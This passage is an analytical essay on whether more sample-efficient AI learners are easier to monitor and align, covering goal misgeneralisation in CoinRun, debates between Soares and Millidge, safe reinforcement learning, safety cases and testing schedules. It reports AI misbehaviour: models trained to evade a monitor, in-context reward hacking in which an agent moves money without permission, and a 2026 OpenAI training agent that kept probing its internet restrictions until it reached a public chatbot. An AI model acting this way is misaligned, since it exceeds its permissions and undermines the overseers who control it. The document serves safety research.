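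After 400 steps on mathematics problems, the smaller model scored an average of 0.39 when trained on easy problems and 0.21 when trained on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that success on the hard problems was too rare for the model to develop consistent ways of reasoning. A method that learned more from each success might therefore produce readable reasoning sooner. But the two models had equal training, and the one trained on hard problems was also less capable, so the result doesn't show which would be easier to monitor at equal ability.

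One weakness of the score is that it tended to be higher in models whose answers drew more on the question and less on the written reasoning, so some of that reasoning may sound plausible but have had little effect on the answer. To test this, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with the score in the larger model, but the agreement varied more between subjects in the smaller one.

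Developers may also be able to make a model's reasoning more informative after RL. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that rewards reasoning for carrying information about what the model will do, without using a monitor's judgements. The method restored useful signs of behaviour even in models that earlier training had taught to evade a monitor. It is still unclear whether the improvement would survive further RL, which matters most for a system that keeps learning after release.

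## Would an efficient learner acquire the intended goals as readily as the skills?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a reward with no flaws. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the agent can't tell from the training data which one its developers meant. A learner that needs fewer examples sees fewer cases in which the goals might differ, so the goal it learns depends more on what it already tends to assume.

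### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose an agent learns to approve or refuse refund requests, and ten yes-or-no facts describe each request, such as whether the customer has a receipt. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible kinds of request, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules for deciding them. Each new kind of request in the training data halves the number of rules that fit the data. After 100 kinds, 2^924 rules remain. For any kind of request the agent hasn't seen, these rules are split evenly between approval and refusal.

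An agent can generalise only if it prefers some rules to others. This preference, called its inductive bias, can come from the training algorithm, the network's design or earlier training. Many learners favour simple rules, for example. A learner with a suitable bias needs few examples because it already favours the right rule.

Bayes' theorem shows when examples can correct an unsuitable bias. For two rules A and B,

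odds of A over B after training = odds before training × (probability of the examples under A / probability of the examples under B)

Suppose rule A is to refund customers with faulty goods and rule B is to refund customers who complain. If the customers who complain in training are exactly those with faulty goods, both rules fit every example equally well, so a learner that starts out favouring B by nine to one still does so after a million examples.

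### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on as many as it needs.

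Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, this one scores badly on the reward, which was correct all along.

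An agent can often collect the coin without pursuing it, so the share of coins collected can hide this failure. In a replication in *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing the failure, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but it collected coins in passing and kept running right. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of levels, and the small difference may only show that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

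Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to pursue the coin if just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level even though their positions in training varied only within the last 20%.

Other games needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agent went to that corner even after they moved the cheese. When they instead trained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, it kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

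### Which goal does the agent prefer?

Another maze experiment shows inductive bias more directly. The agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The goals "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fitted its training equally well, but it chose the gem 89% of the time.

Different parts of one agent can even learn different goals from the same experience. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The actor had learned to go right, even when this took the agent away from the wall, which the critic had learned to value most.

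Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that they can achieve more often. They trained an agent in a game that rewarded it only for opening chests with keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

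### What a shorter training run leaves out

Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 10,000, by accident. A slow learner that trains on 100,000 levels sees about ten such levels. An efficient learner that reaches the same skill in 10,000 levels sees one on average and has a 37% chance of seeing none. Missing these levels makes the shorter training run riskier, because they are the only ones that distinguish the two goals. When the reward is flawed, by contrast, missing rare events could make a short run safer.

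That compares the learners at equal ability. If both instead train on 100,000 levels, each sees about ten misplaced coins, and the efficient learner may learn more from each one. Developers can also move the coin on purpose, but only if they realise that its position matters. If they placed it randomly in 2% of levels, the efficient learner would see 200 such levels among its 10,000.

Efficient learners might also rely less on substitute goals, because they get more from their experience. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward if they train on a substitute for it. Their own experiments don't test whether efficiency has this effect, because they varied the levels and not the efficiency of the algorithm. Without more variety in the training data, efficiency helps only if the learner prefers the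 rule its developers intended.

### Do skills carry over further than goals?

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares argues that "capabilities generalizes better than alignment", where alignment means having the aims that developers intended. He expects some future AI system to become competent far outside its training, and fears that its good behaviour won't extend as far. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it did so by giving them a taste for food and sex. Once people understood enough, they invented contraception, which let them have sex without having children.

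If Soares is right, better sample efficiency will mainly speed up the learning of skills. One argument is that almost any training makes a model more capable, even training that goes wrong. If developers meant to use weather records and loaded Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would still learn Spanish and many facts. Mistakes in teaching values have no such benefit. If raters reward agreeable answers more than sincere ones, the model learns to be agreeable. A model with humane values might even score worse than a single-minded one, because it might question whether solving ten million calculus problems is worthwhile.

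Another argument is that a capable model can correct flawed skills after training. Suppose that, by coincidence, nearly all the logarithm problems in a model's training data had answers starting with 2, and the model learned to expect this. When it later helps to design a bridge, a wrong logarithm will conflict with other results or make the simulation fail. A capable model will find the error and learn to disregard this expectation.

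Suppose training was meant to teach kindness but also rewarded flattery, and the model ends up with the goals of seeming kind and making people depend on it. It may notice this about itself, but these goals don't cause errors in its calculations. Whether it tries to change depends on what it already values, and it might keep the flattery and drop the kindness.

The contrast is convincing for skills where mistakes show up quickly. It is weaker for skills such as medical advice, where the harm may appear ten years later and nobody traces it back to the advice. The argument about values also wouldn't apply to a model that wanted to have the values its trainers intended, because it would treat its taste for flattery as a mistake and report it. Trainers would first have to teach it to want this, and it could learn that goal wrongly too, but one such goal may be easier to teach than the whole of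 human values.

### Using a concept the model already has

One reply is that language models have already learned a lot about human values. Their training text includes enough stories, arguments and court cases for them to predict what people would call cruel or dishonest. Learning this took billions of tokens, which is inefficient, but that training is already done. The models' behaviour is not yet reliably linked to these concepts. Current training seems to teach many separate habits, such as refusing particular kinds of request. A more efficient learner might connect its behaviour to the concepts after a few examples, few enough for people to check each one carefully.

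In principle, a model could learn the intended goal from very few examples. If it has 1,000 concepts that might explain its training and each example rules out half of them, ten examples leave about one. But some concepts, such as "helps people" and "looks helpful to raters", lead to the same answer nearly all the time, so most examples can't distinguish between them.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers look helpful but contain a serious mistake. These are the examples that separate being helpful from merely looking helpful. If hurried raters approve all 20, every one supports the wrong concept. If careful raters catch 18 of the mistakes, 18 examples support the right concept and only two support the wrong one, which is a good case for careful labels. But if an efficient learner needs only 100 labels, a random selection will include about two of these deceptive answers, so staff would have to deliberately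 look for more.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a learner's existing concepts matter. In tests, language models with more human-like internal representations learned human values from less data and took fewer unsafe actions while learning. Sample efficiency and good values may therefore improve together when the efficiency comes from better concepts. This evidence gives no reason to expect the same of methods that save samples by replaying old experience.

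### Between the examples and beyond them

Efficiency might also make a system safer by making it more robust. An efficient learner can generalise across wider gaps between its training examples, so perhaps it can also go further beyond them before its behaviour breaks down.

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former brain-modelling researcher, explains that situations can differ from the training data to different degrees. If a program learns to recognise forks from examples with three and five tines, a fork with four tines falls between the examples, and one with six falls just outside them. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, is unfamiliar in several ways at once. Hoping that a model trained as a chatbot will make good decisions about running the world is more like this last case. A learner that handles cases between its examples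 well may still fail in one so unfamiliar. CoinRun also shows that an agent with robust skills may not have robust goals.

The essay recommends adding examples of the decisions that matter most. In one, a user argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realises that it could influence people into running the world in a way they would like better. Such examples take effort to write, so developers would probably include only a few, and an efficient learner would learn more from them than a less efficient one would.

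The essay also warns that this could backfire. If most of a model's training rewards it for seeking power and a small part teaches it to call itself a helpful assistant, a model that reasons well may conclude that the description is false. Making the model a better learner wouldn't remove the conflict between the two kinds of training.

### Judging is easier than doing

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge disagrees with Soares, arguing that knowing which outcomes are good is much easier than bringing them about. Reward models work fairly well, even though they are often just small additions to large language models and developers rarely spend much effort on them. In mathematics, checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, even in new situations.

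Millidge also points out that an agent unsure whether an outcome is good can assume the worst and avoid it, whereas an agent unsure how to perform a skill has to explore. On this view, an agent needs little data to learn values, and people supply plenty because they love discussing their values. An efficient learner would probably understand people's wishes well before it became dangerously capable.

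CoinRun is a difficult case for this argument, because the critic was trained only to judge situations, and it also learned the wrong thing. But the critic started with no knowledge of coins or why people want them, whereas a language model starts with a lot of relevant knowledge. Another limitation is that caution works only if the agent recognises that a situation is unfamiliar.

Millidge accepts that understanding values isn't enough, and he doesn't fully know how to instil them in an agent that learns partly by trial and error. He also expects a policy trained directly against a reward model, without restraint, to find weaknesses in it. So his thesis is more persuasive about a model's knowledge than about its behaviour, which is what worries Soares.

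### Familiar and unfamiliar choices

The two sides may also have different kinds of AI in mind. People can have opinions about things that nobody knows how to do. Most people oppose creating a super-plague, for instance, but have no idea how to make one. An AI system that learned this opinion could apply it as soon as it became able to make one. Good values may well carry over further than skills, as long as people can understand the choices and object to them.

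The pessimists imagine a system that comes up with ideas, keeps the good ones and builds on them for years without help. It would eventually face choices that its trainers never considered. Suppose someone had designed the first humans and given them a taste for sugar and for views from high places, so that they would find food and spot danger. The designer would be surprised that those humans' descendants eat ice cream and explore imaginary mountains in video games. The tastes haven't changed, but people have invented new ways to satisfy them.

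If this is the right way to reconcile the two views, sample efficiency has a drawback even when a system learns its values correctly at first, because the system would reach unfamiliar choices sooner and people would have less time to work out what they want it to do. Keeping people involved at each step would help, but it would also sacrifice some of the speed.

### Can machines learn values the way people do?

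People seem to learn both skills and social rules from little experience, which suggests that one improvement could help AI systems learn both. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He called this a very fundamental problem.

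According to the newspaper Calcalist, Sutskever partly blamed RL for making models too single-minded. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it but does less well at other things. He also suggested that emotions guide human learning as a value function, such as the critic in CoinRun, guides an RL agent.

If emotions play this role, people learn values from examples with the help of an inductive bias they already share with other people, including feelings such as guilt and sympathy. A machine could match human sample efficiency in programming without any similar bias. The human example shows that values can be learned efficiently, but not that a system that learns skills efficiently will learn values efficiently too.

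### Good behaviour that spreads

Recent experiments suggest that training in good behaviour can carry over widely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual RL data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of training on the usual data alone, the new model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

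They then used only conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Narrow training on bad advice can have the opposite effect, making a model misbehave more broadly.

The rewards mattered as well as the conversations. With the original rewards, scores improved significantly on seven of the ten tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues checked, but on none when they kept the full set of conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. The good behaviour was also harder to undo with instructions. A prompt to give bad medical advice lowered the usual model's average score on health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, but the new model's only from 0.46 to 0.34.

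This is good evidence that a small amount of training can influence behaviour in many areas, as one would expect if the model already had some concept of good conduct. It is much weaker evidence that the model adopted the intended goal. A score of 0.40 still leaves a lot of reward hacking, and a model may behave well because it has learned what graders like. Earlier tests also found that safety training for chatbots carried over poorly when the same models worked as agents. Because Jagadeesh and colleagues used only one kind of learner, their results can't show whether a more efficient one would do better.

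### An experiment that could separate the views

A suitable test would separately measure how quickly a learner acquires a skill and how quickly it acquires a goal. Suppose an agent handles complaints for a shop, and honest answers please customers in 98% of training episodes. In the other 2%, a lie would please them more, but the reward correctly favours honesty. A slow learner needs 10,000 episodes to do the job well, and 200 of these difficult cases before it reliably chooses honesty. An efficient learner becomes equally skilled in 1,000 episodes.

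| Learner | Episodes | Difficult cases needed | Difficult cases seen | Reliably honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | Yes |
| Efficient at skills and goals | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Efficient at skills only | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | No |

Researchers could train two copies of the same language model with algorithms of different efficiency, stop each at the same level of skill, and test both on new cases where honesty and pleasing the customer conflict. By varying the share of such cases in training from zero to 20%, they could find out how many each learner needs to learn honesty. If the efficient learner needs about a tenth as many as the other, it acquires the intended goals as readily as the skills. If it still needs 200, Soares's worry applies to it, and with a 2% share it would finish training skilled but willing to lie to please customers.

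The runs with no difficult cases would show which goal each learner adopts when its training fits both. Researchers should also repeat the test with an invented company rule in place of honesty. If the efficient learner learns honesty from 20 cases but needs 200 for the invented rule, its advantage probably comes from a concept it already had.

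## Is a fast learner safer to train, and does it stay safe as it goes on learning?

An agent can do damage long before it has settled on any goal. A delivery robot that hasn't yet learned to avoid people may run into them while it practises. If it has one accident in every 10,000 environment steps, it will have about 1,000 accidents over a training run of 10 million steps, while a robot with the same accident rate that reaches the same skill in 100,000 steps will have about ten.

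This calculation compares learners at equal ability. If the efficient robot also trains for 10 million steps and its accident rate stays constant, it has 1,000 accidents too. But the rate should fall as a robot improves, and sooner for a fast learner, so the efficient robot could have fewer accidents even over the same number of steps.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) compared two learners in two very simple games, in which a character had to cross a small grid without stepping into a fire, or an island without falling into the water. One learner used ordinary trial and error. The other first learned to predict the results of its moves, planned with those predictions, and then used its successful routes as a starting point for ordinary RL. Over 1,200 episodes each, the first learner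 had 162 catastrophes on the grid and 188 on the island, while the second had 49 and 100. The second learner also reached the maximum reward in both games, which the first never did. Some of the improvement may have come from planning ahead rather than from learning faster.

Prakash and colleagues also had a person watch the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000 steps, and block dangerous moves. A network trained on those decisions then took over. With this protection, the efficient learner had seven catastrophes on the grid and 22 on the island, compared with 54 and 157 for the ordinary learner. The network was also more accurate when it was trained on the efficient learner's moves. After 1,000 supervised steps on the island, its decisions matched the person's 89% of the time, compared with 78% when it was trained on the ordinary learner's moves.

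### Keeping cost separate from reward

A trainer could simply subtract points for accidents, but the agent might then find them worth having. If a delivery earns 10 points and a collision loses 5, a robot that gains one extra delivery per collision comes out ahead. Safe reinforcement learning usually counts harm as a separate cost and sets a limit on it:

maximise average reward per episode, subject to average cost per episode ≤ b

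The cost might be the number of moments when the robot goes too fast, and b is the highest cost the trainer will accept.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, introduced a method of this kind called ESPO. After each batch of experience, ESPO estimates the policy's cost and chooses one of three updates:

- If the cost is well below the limit, the update aims only at a higher reward.
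- If the cost is close to the limit, the update aims at both a higher reward and a lower cost.
- If the cost is clearly above the limit, the update aims only at a lower cost.

Near the limit, the two aims may conflict, because a change that raises the reward would also raise the cost. ESPO can then collect more experience before the next update, and it collects less when there is no conflict. On some tasks, ESPO was set never to collect more than the standard amount, so the whole saving came from collecting less when the aims did not conflict.

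On five simulated robot tasks, ESPO used between 5.1 and 7.6 million steps, while rival methods used 8 or 10 million. Gu and colleagues report a saving of 25–29%. ESPO generally earned at least as much reward as its rivals and kept the safety cost within the limit, which several rivals struggled to do. On a task where a simulated humanoid had to stand up, ESPO used three of its 500 updates purely to reduce cost, whereas CRPO, an older method, used 322.

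That last comparison makes ESPO look better than it should, because a policy slightly over the limit falls into ESPO's middle category, which accounted for another 199 updates. CRPO has no such category. The counts also show how often the policy needed correcting, not how many accidents occurred.

On one of the two sets of tasks, the researchers also ignored cost for the first 40 of 500 rounds of training to encourage exploration. At the standard 16,000 steps per round, that is 640,000 steps without attention to safety. This does no harm in a simulation, but early training is when a real robot would be most dangerous, and it could break itself or injure someone. ESPO therefore shows that a method can save samples without giving up safety in the final policy, but it gives less evidence about safety from the start of training.

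### Dangers that a short run never meets

An agent can also stay within a limit on average harm and still cause a rare disaster, because thousands of harmless episodes bring the average down. Suppose a delivery robot meets an icy slope about once every 50,000 steps and needs five slips to learn to slow down. In 10 million steps, it meets about 200 such slopes, which is enough to learn. In 100,000 steps, it meets two on average and has a 14% chance of meeting none.

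The robot slips about twice during the short training run instead of five times, but it is then usually released before it has learned to slow down on ice. If customers' robots take 10 million steps a year in total, they will meet about 200 icy slopes a year, so the accidents happen on the street instead of the test track. A robot that could learn from one slip would do much better, though it would still have to meet the ice once.

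Trainers can deliberately expose the robot to a danger such as ice, with cushions and a person holding a stop button, or they can simulate the danger. Both methods require someone to anticipate the danger, and a simulation of ice must also get the friction roughly right. A person who blocks dangerous moves, as in the island game, can keep the learner out of the water altogether, but only if that person recognises the water.

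Language models have an advantage here because their training text describes many dangers they have never encountered. An agent doesn't need to delete a company's database to learn that this would be bad, and its developers can add a warning in one sentence. But the agent may not follow a warning it understands, especially when the forbidden action would help it finish a task.

### Incidents with language-model agents

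Suppose a coding agent needs a million episodes to learn its job. During the last fifth of them, it is skilled enough to break out of its test environment, and it breaks out once in 50,000 episodes, or four times on average. An agent that learns ten times as efficiently spends only 20,000 episodes at this skill level and has a 67% chance of never breaking out during training.

If both agents train for the same number of episodes, the efficient one is much less safe. It becomes skilled enough to cause incidents after 80,000 episodes and causes about 18 over the remaining 920,000. Episode length also matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If an efficient agent needs a tenth as many episodes but each lasts ten times as long, it may have just as many of these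 opportunities as a less efficient agent.

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent had to find obscure information offline and that its searches had been inconclusive. It tried to contact the chatbot directly, failed, and kept testing the restrictions until it got through. It then sent 18 requests for help with its task.

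Fewer episodes would have given the agent fewer chances to do this. But the task's difficulty probably mattered too, as it did in July, when many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks. An efficient learner given a larger share of such tasks could cause as many incidents in a shorter run.

OpenAI's automatic shutdown didn't work, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after they received an alert. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had described new rules that would require staff to pause a run immediately if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

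A delay like this is more serious with a fast learner. At 1,000 episodes an hour, 2,500 episodes pass in two and a half hours. That is 0.25% of the training run for a learner that needs a million episodes, but 5% for one that needs 50,000. If the forbidden action also earns a reward, the fast learner may have learned to take it by the time anyone intervenes.

### Arguing that a training run is safe

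OpenAI said its safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people.

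Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that AI agents and people check the training data, that graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and that an urgent alert can pause a training run automatically. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone also looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run.

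By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training without live internet access, while teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. A model must also pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

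A safety case for training can become outdated during the run because training changes the model. A sandbox that can hold the model at the start may no longer hold it 10,000 episodes later. A fast learner reaches that point in fewer episodes, so its safety case should state the highest level of ability it covers, and the run should stop at that level for a new review.

Efficiency could free up computation for such precautions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that closer monitoring adds about 20% to the computation OpenAI uses in development. If a new method needed a quarter fewer rollouts of the same length, the total with monitoring would be 0.75 × 1.2, or 90% of the original computation. The developer would have to accept a saving of 10% instead of 25%.

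### Twenty tests or one

AI companies' safety policies also set out when to test for dangerous abilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 200,000 episodes to develop and the company tests the model every 10,000. The company can watch the ability grow over 20 tests. If a new learner is 20 times as efficient, the ability takes only 10,000 episodes to develop, so it is already complete by the first test.

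Some precautions have to be ready before training ends. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for a system that reaches the highest level of risk, called Critical. A company that learns from its only test that a system has reached this level has no time to prepare them.

The company could schedule tests by how much the model has improved instead of by the number of episodes. If it tests after every twentieth of the expected improvement, both learners get 20 tests, and the efficient one is tested every 500 episodes. This schedule makes training take longer. In the table, training is assumed to run at 1,000 episodes a day and to pause for two days for each test.

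| | Slow learner | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes until the dangerous ability | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Tests, if one every 10,000 episodes | 20 | 1 |
| Tests, if tied to improvement | 20 | 20 |
| Days of training | 200 | 10 |
| Days of training and 20 tests | 240 | 50 |

With 20 tests each, the efficient learner finishes 4.8 times as fast as the slow one, compared with 20 times as fast without tests. Testing takes up 17% of the slow project's time but 80% of the efficient one's, so the efficient learner's developer has a much stronger reason to cut it. Training could continue during each two-day test, but the efficient learner would get a fifth of the way to the dangerous ability in that time, and the results would describe an earlier version of the model. The problem is less serious where each episode takes weeks of real-world work, because that leaves time to test between episodes.

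Tests tied to improvement also need an easy way to measure it often. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Under the proposal, developers would demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to base common benchmarks partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

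Perplexity is convenient for following pre-training, which teaches the kind of prediction it measures, but it is a poor guide to RL. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could learn through RL to break into computers without its perplexity changing enough to trigger a test. OpenAI also proposes to use other evaluations, which would have to catch most of the dangerous abilities that a fast learner gains through RL.

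A company that stops for every test may also fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause in September as a reason for common standards. Sample efficiency strengthens the case for them, because a rival that skips a 40-day series of tests could train its efficient learner four times in those 40 days.

### Learning without new weights

All these tests are done before a model's release, but the model may go on learning afterwards, either in context or by updating its weights. When it learns in context, as when it reads the documentation for an unfamiliar tool, its weights stay the same and it loses what it learned once the text is gone. A weight update can affect every later conversation, including ones on other subjects, and nobody can directly read what the model learned from it.

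Many agents also keep notes between tasks. Lessons in these notes persist, as lessons in the weights do, but staff can read the notes and delete the bad ones.

Learning in context can be enough to produce reward hacking. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studied models that see the results of their earlier actions and try to improve on them. A model that revised its tweets to get more engagement also made them more toxic. In another example, an agent had to pay a bill from an account that didn't hold enough money. After an error message, it moved money from another account without permission.

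These models went wrong without any retraining, because they responded to feedback. Tests made up of single, unconnected questions don't provide feedback, so Pan and colleagues argue that such tests miss some of the most harmful behaviour.

OpenAI's incident in September was similar. The agent's first attempt to reach the chatbot failed, but it learned enough from further attempts to get through within the same task. This happened in training, but a released agent could learn from a blocked request in the same way. Few measures of sample efficiency would record this kind of learning, because it happens within a single episode.

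Longer tasks leave more room for feedback to cause failures. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a long-running model, in limited use by employees, had failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The report doesn't separate failures caused by feedback from those caused by persistence alone, but either kind would be hard to find with short tests.

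### A model that is no longer the one tested

By late 2026, learning in context was routine, but continual learning, in which a system keeps updating its weights as it works, was at a much earlier stage for general-purpose models. Gou and colleagues trained an agent's experience into its weights and saved many trials, but only in experiments on a chosen set of tasks.

Companies usually change released models by issuing new versions, which they can test first. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in 2025 that developers were increasingly updating models without fully retraining them, and that OpenAI planned automated tests to keep up. A system that updated itself every night would need these tests after each update.

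Suppose a shop's agent keeps learning from its conversations and discovers that customers stop complaining when it promises a refund, even one the shop won't pay. The agent has 100 relevant conversations a day, and the shop tests it once a week. A slow learner that needs 2,000 conversations to adopt the habit takes 20 days, so the shop tests it twice while the habit is forming. A learner that needs 20 conversations adopts it in less than five hours and could mislead customers for most of a week before the next test.

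Test results go out of date sooner for an agent that learns faster. If the shop's agent passed a thorough test in January, a slow learner may still behave much the same in early February, while a fast one could have picked up dozens of new habits, each from a few conversations. Users could also deliberately teach the fast learner bad habits in far fewer conversations.

### Correcting mistakes quickly

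The same speed helps when the lesson is good. Suppose a hospital's agent makes the same dosing mistake once a day, and a pharmacist corrects it each time. An agent that needs 500 corrections would go on making the mistake for more than 16 months, while one that needs five would stop within a week. In OpenAI's experiments with insecure code, about 120 good examples almost completely reversed the damage, which suggests that small repairs can work even when the original fault affects many subjects.

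But the pharmacist has to notice the mistake, and the agent has to draw the right conclusion from the corrections. If all five corrections involve elderly patients, the agent might start giving lower doses to everyone over 70, and a fast learner would apply that wrong rule as quickly as the right one.

The hospital can protect itself by collecting a week's corrections, training a copy of the agent on them, and testing the copy on both old and new cases. If the copy does worse than the current version, the hospital doesn't adopt it. Patients would wait up to a week longer for each improvement, so staff might first add an urgent correction to the agent's written instructions, where it would take effect immediately and be as easy to remove as it was to add.
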